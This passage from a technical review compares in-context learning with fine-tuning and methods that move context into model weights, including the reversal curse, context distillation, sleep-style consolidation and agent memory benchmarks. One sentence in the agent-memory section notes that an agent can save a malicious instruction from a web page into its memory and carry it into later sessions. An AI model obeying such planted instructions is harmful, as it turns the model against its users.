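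Written reasoning can also make models worse at retrieving information from the context. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models had to look up a value in the context, either directly or after solving a maths problem that determined which value they needed. They solved the maths problem reliably but were then much worse at the look-up than when they did it directly. Even when the researchers supplied the right key and the exact words before the value, the models often made the value up.

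Developers can partly avoid these problems by keeping contexts short. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that models lose little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when software frequently compacts the context. This suggests that much of the text in a long context is unnecessary, at least for those tasks.

### Rules or resemblance

Suppose a red circle and a red square are each called "dax", a blue square is called "wug", and someone has to name a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three examples, so someone looking for a simple rule will say "wug". Someone who compares the blue circle with each example will be undecided, because it shares its colour with the wug and its shape with one dax.

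Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers this test, using pairs of vectors in place of colours and shapes. In one version, the labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network learned them in its weights, and it then followed the rule every time. In the other, they first trained the network to use labelled examples in its context, then put the three kinds of item in that context. The network chose the two labels about equally often, as a learner that relies on resemblance would.

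This fits the finding of Bertsch and colleagues that models given long prompts mostly look up similar examples. But a transformer can also use its context by applying a rule. When Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences that required the simple rule, it also applied the rule to new examples in its context. They then tested pretrained language models on colours and shapes with nonsense labels. A model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion relied on resemblance alone. They suggest that language contains many simple rules and that only larger models learn to look for them. They did not test how language models generalise from their weights, because this would have required retraining the models on controlled data.

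### The reversal curse

Facts in the weights can be hard to use. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts gave the name first and 30 gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
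|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After being trained on facts that put a name before its description, GPT-3 was prompted with the description and gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Berglund and colleagues tried other models, more data, and extra facts stated in both orders, but none of these helped. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

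GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but identified the child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because outsiders can't check how often GPT-4's training text gave the names in each order, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal details about private individuals.

The likely cause is that next-token training teaches a network to produce later words from earlier ones. From the sentence about Daphne Barrington, GPT-3 learns to produce the film's title after her name, but nothing trains it to produce her name after the title. Meng and colleagues found the same asymmetry with ROME, where changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. In a prompt, the name comes before the title, so the vectors stored for the title can already contain information about the name. When a question mentions the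 title, the model can attend to those vectors and retrieve the name.

If this is right, the problem lies in how developers train models, and a model could store facts in its weights and recall them in either direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this. GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, scored about 80% on one of the reversal tests, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text, and greatly improved their performance on reversals.

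### The same facts in both places

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematic. Using several sets of invented facts, they either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a whole set or put the set in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the facts overlapped and long contexts caused interference.

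On Berglund and colleagues' questions about celebrities, the model reversed facts almost perfectly when they were in its context and almost never after fine-tuning. The questions were multiple choice with four names, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it always chose a name it had learned to produce at the end of a training sentence, and the right name was never one of those. Its score therefore reflects a learned preference for certain answers as well as an inability to reverse the fact.

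Context's advantage was smaller with nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was large for syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

The most realistic test used 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words so the model couldn't rely on pretraining. Putting the information in context worked better than fine-tuning overall, but it hardly helped when the model had seen only one fact about a category and had to infer everything else. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals here, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from related facts. For example, if the training text says eagles have wings, a model can guess that an eagle is a bird without reversing "birds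 include eagles".

Lampinen and colleagues then used what the model could infer in context to improve its fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write out what followed from the training facts and added the results to the fine-tuning data. For example, it could write "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". After fine-tuning on the enlarged set, the model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as it had with the facts in its context, and better on several other tests.

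The extra sentences only stated facts about the invented world that the original set already implied. Fine-tuning on the original set alone had not made those facts available to the model. The model could therefore store them in its weights in a usable form once the training text stated them explicitly. The experiments used only one model, which is now old, and mostly nonsense words, which seem to make facts in context harder to use.

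### When fine-tuning does better

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a grammar. One grammar has rules that combine short digit sequences, such as "3 1" and "1 2 3", into longer strings. The strings have no meaning, so a model has to learn the patterns from examples. The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

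They measured whether a model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with a single error, rather than asking it to write strings. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen models. Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning when the number of examples was the same. In Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and one Llama 2 model, learning from the prompt came close to fine-tuning. Larger models within a family sometimes learned better from the prompt, but size made little difference to fine-tuning.

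Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on strings from the altered languages. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

This tie is weak evidence about which method is more flexible. "Glon are less dangerous than femp" follows from "femp are more dangerous than glon", so a learner who has understood the fact can answer correctly. But strings from a language with five altered rules do not follow from strings in the original language, so even a perfect learner of the original grammar would have no reason to accept them.

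The results on the original language seem to contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues because the two groups tested different abilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make strings like those in training more probable, which is what the grammar test measures. But it never made the answer to a question about a reversed fact more probable. With the fact in context, the model can use what it has already learned about reading and reasoning in English, such as that "more" becomes "less" when a comparison is reversed. Pretraining helps much less with an arbitrary grammar of digits.

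The effect of changing the symbols in the grammars supports this explanation. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the rules the same but used tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, learning from context suffered more than fine-tuning did. The models also matter. Lampinen and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, while Ghosh and colleagues used smaller models without instruction tuning.

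Earlier comparisons disagreed partly because they were unfair. Ghosh and colleagues list studies that gave in-context learning and fine-tuning different numbers of examples or different sizes of model, and others that fine-tuned for only one or a few passes through the data. They gave both methods the same examples and used the best setting for each, but the result still depends on the task. On MNLI, a test of whether one English sentence follows from another, they found that fine-tuning generalised better than in-context learning to a different kind of data.

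### A common measure for context and weights

Chlon and Huang proposed a way to measure both methods in the same units. If the right answer has a probability of $p_0$ without the new material and $p$ with it, the gain is $\log_2(p/p_0)$ bits. For a memory $Z$, which can be either a cache or a set of fine-tuned weights, they proved that the average gain has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = \underbrace{I(Q;Z)}_{\text{bits stored}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0)}_{\text{prior repair}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}(P^*_{Q|Z} \,\|\, p_Z)}_{\text{decoding loss}}$$

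Here $Q$ is the answer, $P^*$ stands for the true probabilities, $p_Z$ is the model's prediction with the memory, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The terms are:

- **Bits stored:** how much the memory reveals about the answer.
- **Prior repair:** how far the model's prediction without the memory was from the true overall frequencies of the answers.
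- **Decoding loss:** how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one that the memory would allow.

Suppose that each prompt randomly assigns "foo" and "bar" to good and bad film reviews. Without examples, the model gives each word a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest over other text. Over many prompts, each word is right half the time, so the prior repair is the gain from raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5, or $\log_2(0.5/0.1) \approx 2.32$ bits. Correct examples also show which word means "good", which adds 1 stored bit. Together, these 3.32 bits would raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 1. If the model reaches only 0.8, it gains 3 bits, and the decoding loss is the remaining 0.32 bits.

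With random labels, the examples give no information about which word means "good", so zero bits are stored. The gain can still reach 2.32 bits, because the examples show that the answer is one of the two words. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why random labels helped in Min and colleagues' experiments.

When the labels are familiar, prior repair can account for even more of the improvement. The right label for a glowing review is "positive" in every prompt, so the examples don't have to reveal it, and prior repair can produce the entire rise from 0.1 to certainty. This helps explain why random labels often hurt performance so little when the words were "positive" and "negative", while models need consistent pairs to use "foo" and "bar".

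The formula gives a limit on what random labels can achieve but doesn't predict that a model will reach it. It also concerns probabilities, whereas Min and colleagues scored the answers that models chose. The proof is a few lines of algebra that holds for any model, so, like Dherin and colleagues' theorem, it can't show what happens inside a particular one.

As long as the whole context fits in the window, a transformer's cache retains all of its information, so fine-tuning on the same information can outperform it only if the model uses its weights better than its cache. The size of that advantage is therefore a lower bound on the decoding loss, which is the information in the context that the model fails to use. Chlon and Huang tested this on passages of Shakespeare with GPT-2, a model from 2019. Fine-tuning beat the cache by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token on new passages, so the decoding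 loss was at least that large. GPT-2 was the only language model on which they compared context with fine-tuning. They used two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 mini, only to judge whether evidence supported a claim. The size of the decoding loss in current models remains unknown.

The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve information stored in the weights. Berglund and colleagues' GPT-3 could often answer in the direction it had been trained on, so its weights held the link between name and description, but it couldn't use that link in reverse.

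If the material is too long for the context window, the cache loses whatever doesn't fit. Chlon and Huang measured this on a small transformer trained on regression problems, for which they could calculate every term. When all the examples fitted in the window, the cache outperformed fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. They then limited the cache to the last 8 examples, while fine-tuning used all of them. Fine-tuning overtook the cache at 128 examples, and at 1,024 it gained 10.7 of the possible 11.5 bits.

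## Making temporary information last: from context to weights (2022–2026)

Suppose that a bank uses a long prompt to teach a language model its own categories for customers' messages. The bank has to supply the same prompt again in every new session. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. Developers have three ways round the problem:

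1. Save text outside the model, such as notes or past examples, and put the relevant parts into a later prompt.
2. Save the key-value cache, usually in a compressed form, and load it again.
3. Change the weights, so that the model behaves differently with nothing extra in the prompt.

Only the third is consolidation, which moves information from the context into the weights. *Cortex* (2026) proposes two measures. The consolidation rate is how much of a context's benefit the updated model keeps without the context, and the retention rate is how well the model still does on other questions. A model that does badly even with the context may lack the ability to use the information, which consolidation is not meant to fix.

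### Training a model to match its own prompted answers

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, describe a general method for consolidation. Applied to the fruit prompt, context distillation would go as follows:

1. Collect many English words, without their translations.
2. Give the model the three demonstrations and one of these words, and record its probabilities for the answer. In this role the model is the teacher.
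3. Give a copy of the model, the student, only the word and the arrow. Adjust the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. Repeat with the other words.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the context, $x$ is an input, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

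Snell and colleagues first tried this with an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks. The teacher's prompt contained a task description and four examples. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the model scored 43.4 with the prompt and 9.0 without it. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without the prompt, keeping about 75% of the prompt's benefit while processing about an eleventh as many tokens.

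They also compared distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The task was to turn English questions into database queries.

| Method | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 13.4% | 18.9% |
| Context distillation | 22.1% | 27.9% |

Fine-tuning used only four or eight questions. In distillation, the model wrote more questions, and the student was trained on the teacher's answers to them. The inferred sentences in Lampinen and colleagues' work helped fine-tuning in a similar way.

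Snell and colleagues also checked for forgetting when they distilled the written steps of eight-digit addition. The student's accuracy at giving the sum directly rose from 1% to 17%, and its score on older language tasks stayed about the same (57 before, 58 after). But to prevent forgetting, they had mixed about 65,000 examples of the older tasks with 10,000 new ones, which a developer without suitable old data could not do.

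Sometimes a developer wants the model to forget. In another test, the researchers trained the model to do one of four tasks depending on a number in the prompt, then reassigned the numbers. After a second round of distillation, accuracy was 70% with the right number and, as intended, only 16% with a wrong one. This worked only if the training data for each number included texts from all four tasks. Otherwise the model mostly ignored the number and chose the task by the kind of text, which gave 61% accuracy even with the wrong number.

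### Training the cache instead

Training can also change the cache and leave the weights as they are. For long documents, *Cartridges* trains a small cache until the model gives much the same answers with it as with the whole document. The model writes its own practice questions, a step called self-study. Under one instruction, it writes a question about a detail that only the document can supply, and under another, it writes one that combines the document with outside knowledge.

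Training a cache on a document takes time, but answering later questions about it then takes less computation. The software can save the trained cache, load it in another session or delete it. Running the document through the model again would rebuild an ordinary cache but not a trained one, which isn't computed directly from the text.

*PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a compressed cache with a change to the weights. The method compares the model's activations with the full and compressed caches on text based on the document, then uses ridge regression to calculate one correction for each feed-forward layer. In one question-answering test, reducing the cache to a fifth of its size raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.8 to 18.2, and the correction lowered it to 12.2. When the correction was calculated from self-study practice text instead, perplexity fell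 only to 17.0, so the correction depends heavily on the choice of text.

The correction changes the weights, but the system needs a different correction for each document. Information in the weights can therefore be temporary, just as a saved cache can last for years.

### Weights that change during use

Test-time training is another case of this. For each ARC puzzle, a typical system makes a small training set from the demonstrations, fine-tunes the model on it, answers, and then restores the original weights, so the model keeps nothing it learned from the puzzle.

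*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on ARC puzzles. Prompting solved none of them, and test-time training solved 10%. SEAL, in which a model also learns to write useful training data for itself, solved 72.5%. The researchers used only eight puzzles, after leaving out those that standard methods couldn't solve, so the figures don't show how well the methods do on ARC as a whole.

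*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes models that update their core memory while they run, similar to the older fast-weight networks. *Nested Learning* places all such designs on one scale based on how often each part of a network changes. A transformer has only the two extremes of that scale, since its cache changes with every token and its feed-forward weights never change after training.

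To fill the gap, Behrouz and colleagues propose a chain of feed-forward blocks that change at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Block $\ell$ collects error signals over $C_\ell$ tokens and then applies them together:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \sum_{t=i-C_\ell}^{i} \eta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_\ell; x_t) \qquad \text{when } i \text{ is a multiple of } C_\ell$$

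Here $i$ is the current position in the text and $\eta_t$ sets the size of each step. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose information, while slow blocks keep it longer. Hope, a model built this way, is meant to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks damages a network's performance on old ones. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) hoped the approach might avoid it completely. *Language Models Need Sleep*, however, says that such updates only postpone forgetting, because the network's capacity stays the same.

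### A sleep phase

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of 27 October 2026, presents the proposed solution, a phase in which the model takes in little or no new text and consolidates what it has. When a fast block is due for an update, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block and freezes the others.
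3. It trains the new weights until the model with the pending update behaves like the model before it. The model generates the training text itself.
4. It applies the update and clears the extra weights that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.

This is close to context distillation, except that the teacher is the model just before it loses some information. A second stage, "dreaming", builds on SEAL. The model writes texts based on the new material. The software then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the model for texts that improve performance. This training takes much more computation than rereading a prompt.

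Behrouz and colleagues measured retention by having models learn Wikipedia passages and then answer questions without seeing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
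| Sleep method without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain disappears without dreaming, and SEAL had already achieved most of that gain. The consolidation stage adds a few points. As with context distillation, the training text the model writes seems to matter more than the original passage.

To measure forgetting, the researchers had models learn two languages in turn, Manchu and Kalamang. Ordinary in-context learning got much worse when the model had to learn both. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Fine-tuning and *Cartridges* each did worse than ordinary in-context learning on at least one language. This is good evidence that the method reduces forgetting over two steps, but a deployed model would need to keep learning over hundreds of steps.

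### Having another model edit the weights

Skianis and Likas tested a very different method, called weight-space programming, in which a frontier model edits a small model's weights directly. The frontier model had access to the weights of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 16 examples of a task, and the exact test format. It could run the small model up to 50 times but could not use gradient descent.

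The six tasks were giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming past tenses, translating English to French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. After the edit, the small model had to do the task without examples in its prompt. Before the edit, it scored 0.3%.

| Method | Accuracy | Finished runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | – | None |
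| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 16 of 18 | 8,512 |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 14 of 18 | 4.4 million |
| Edits by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 16 of 18 | 374,080 |
| Edits by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 18 of 18 | 545,664 |
| Fine-tuning, one rank-one change | 88.2% | 18 of 18 | 4.4 million |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 18 of 18 | 494 million |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | 87.9% | 18 of 18 | 22 million |
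| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | 18 of 18 | 494 million |

The editors' scores cover only finished edits. If we include the unfinished ones, Opus 5.5 drops to 80.5% and Gemini 4 to 87.6%.

The editors also benefited from already knowing the tasks. In about half of the runs they added examples of their own, which in some cases covered nearly all the hidden test questions. When Skianis and Likas allowed them only the 16 examples, Gemini 4 scored 85.8%, GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, and Fable 5.1 79.5% on the one set of examples it tried. When Gemini 4 was instead given a one-sentence description of the task and 16 inputs without answers, its finished edits still reached 94%. So the editor often used the examples mainly to identify which task to install, much as in the retrieval account of few-shot learning.

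In 89 of 138 runs that the researchers classified, the editor's main strategy was to write in the task vector, the shift in activations that demonstrations cause. The smallest edits put it in a few feed-forward units, each with a key and a value. The key $k$ matches the end of a prompt in the test's format, and the value $v$ is the task vector. When the key matches to any degree, the unit adds roughly

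$$(k \cdot x)^2\, v$$

to the model's activations, where $x$ is the current token's vector. A full match of 1 adds the whole task vector, while a match of 0.1 adds only 1% of it. Ordinary text therefore hardly activates the unit.

This also makes the edits fragile. When Skianis and Likas reworded the test as a question and answer, the accuracy of Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while prompting kept 89%. The unit responded much more to the format than to the task, and it was also strongly active on the other five tasks. Telling an editor that it would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but its edits scored 20.9% on five further wordings. On those five, fine-tuned models scored 17 to 30%, compared with 79.9% for prompts whose examples used the new wording.

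A fixed rank-one change based on Dherin and colleagues' formula also reached only 13%, this time on the original wording. Their theorem guarantees an exact change for one query, but this test used the same change for every query. Skianis and Likas acknowledge that an improved version might do better.

Most edits left ordinary text prediction intact, but some interfered with other skills. Gemini 4's edits lowered the small model's few-shot accuracy on the other tasks by an average of 13 points. Edits for two different tasks rarely worked together in one model. A run cost about \$1 with GPT-6 Astra and \$4 to \$7 with the other editors.

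On harder tasks, the results depended on model size. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemini 4's six finished edits averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for fine-tuning with added matrices. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Gemini 4's edit for giving the length of a word scored 16%, while prompting scored 98%.

### The case that saved text is only a memo

Most AI agents avoid these difficulties by keeping notes in files or a database. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) object in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that the agent hasn't internalised anything it stores this way. A person who writes a lesson in a diary has to consult the diary until they have absorbed the lesson and can use it anywhere. An agent with a thousand notes still starts each session with its original weights, so without the notes it is no more competent than it was on its first day.

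Their theorem concerns a subject with $k$ basic concepts and a rule that gives the right answer for each pair. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the store holds the answers for $n$ of them. For the other pairs, the model has to infer the answer from retrieved examples, and the theorem assumes that it succeeds at most a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the time. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar\alpha$$

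With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If $\bar\alpha$ is 0.6, the store must hold at least 3,713 of them for the agent to reach 90% accuracy. For a learner that can put the rule into its weights, the number of examples needed depends on the rule's complexity and can be far smaller if the rule is simple.

The conclusion depends on $\bar\alpha$ staying below the target accuracy. Xu and colleagues accept that the theorem gives weights no advantage if the model can work out the rule from the retrieved examples. The same applies if the model can follow the rule from a written note. They expect $\bar\alpha$ to stay below the target for specialised rules that were rare in pretraining, such as a company's legal conventions.

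The theorem also assumes that learning through weight updates is effective, but a model fine-tuned on "A is B" can fail to learn even that "B is A". Xu and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this point. One study found that agents did better when they stored their reflections in weights instead of text, especially on new types of question. Another found that fine-tuning and in-context learning generalised about equally well.

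Developers can inspect saved text, undo changes to it and delete it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge these practical advantages and call retrieval the right choice for the products that use it. If a bank changes its refund limit, an employee can correct one line in a file. But an agent that updates its store automatically can save a malicious instruction from a web page and carry it into later sessions. Ordinary mistakes can persist too. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a process, also called "dreaming", that helps Claude organise its memory and correct such mistakes.

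### Plain context against dedicated memory systems

Writing good notes is hard. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve over a series of related problems. (It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML and is unrelated to Tencent's CL-bench.) In one of its six subjects, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names. An agent that remembers what the columns mean needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

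To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system with its history and again with a fresh start on every problem:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{history}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible. If a system scores 40% from a fresh start and 55% with its history, its gain is 25%.

| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost |
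|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | \$30.40 |
| History, compacted when long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | \$38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | \$31.50 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | \$18.40 |
| Extracted memories, retrieved by relevance (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | \$18.30 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | \$62.80 |
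| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | \$14.30 |
| Whole history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | \$15.20 |
| Its own notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | \$13.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history in context beats dedicated memory systems. The best result and most of the comparisons support this, but Mem0 tied with plain context on GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the differences are within the margins of error, which range from about 3 to 9 points.

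The pattern probably arises because an agent must decide what to write down before it knows what later problems will require. The full history keeps details that a summary leaves out. But even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, and agents often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

The test favours plain context in one respect, because each series has only tens of problems, whereas several months of history might not fit in the context window. It also included no system that changes its weights, so it can't show whether agents would learn more by internalising their experience, as Xu and colleagues argue.
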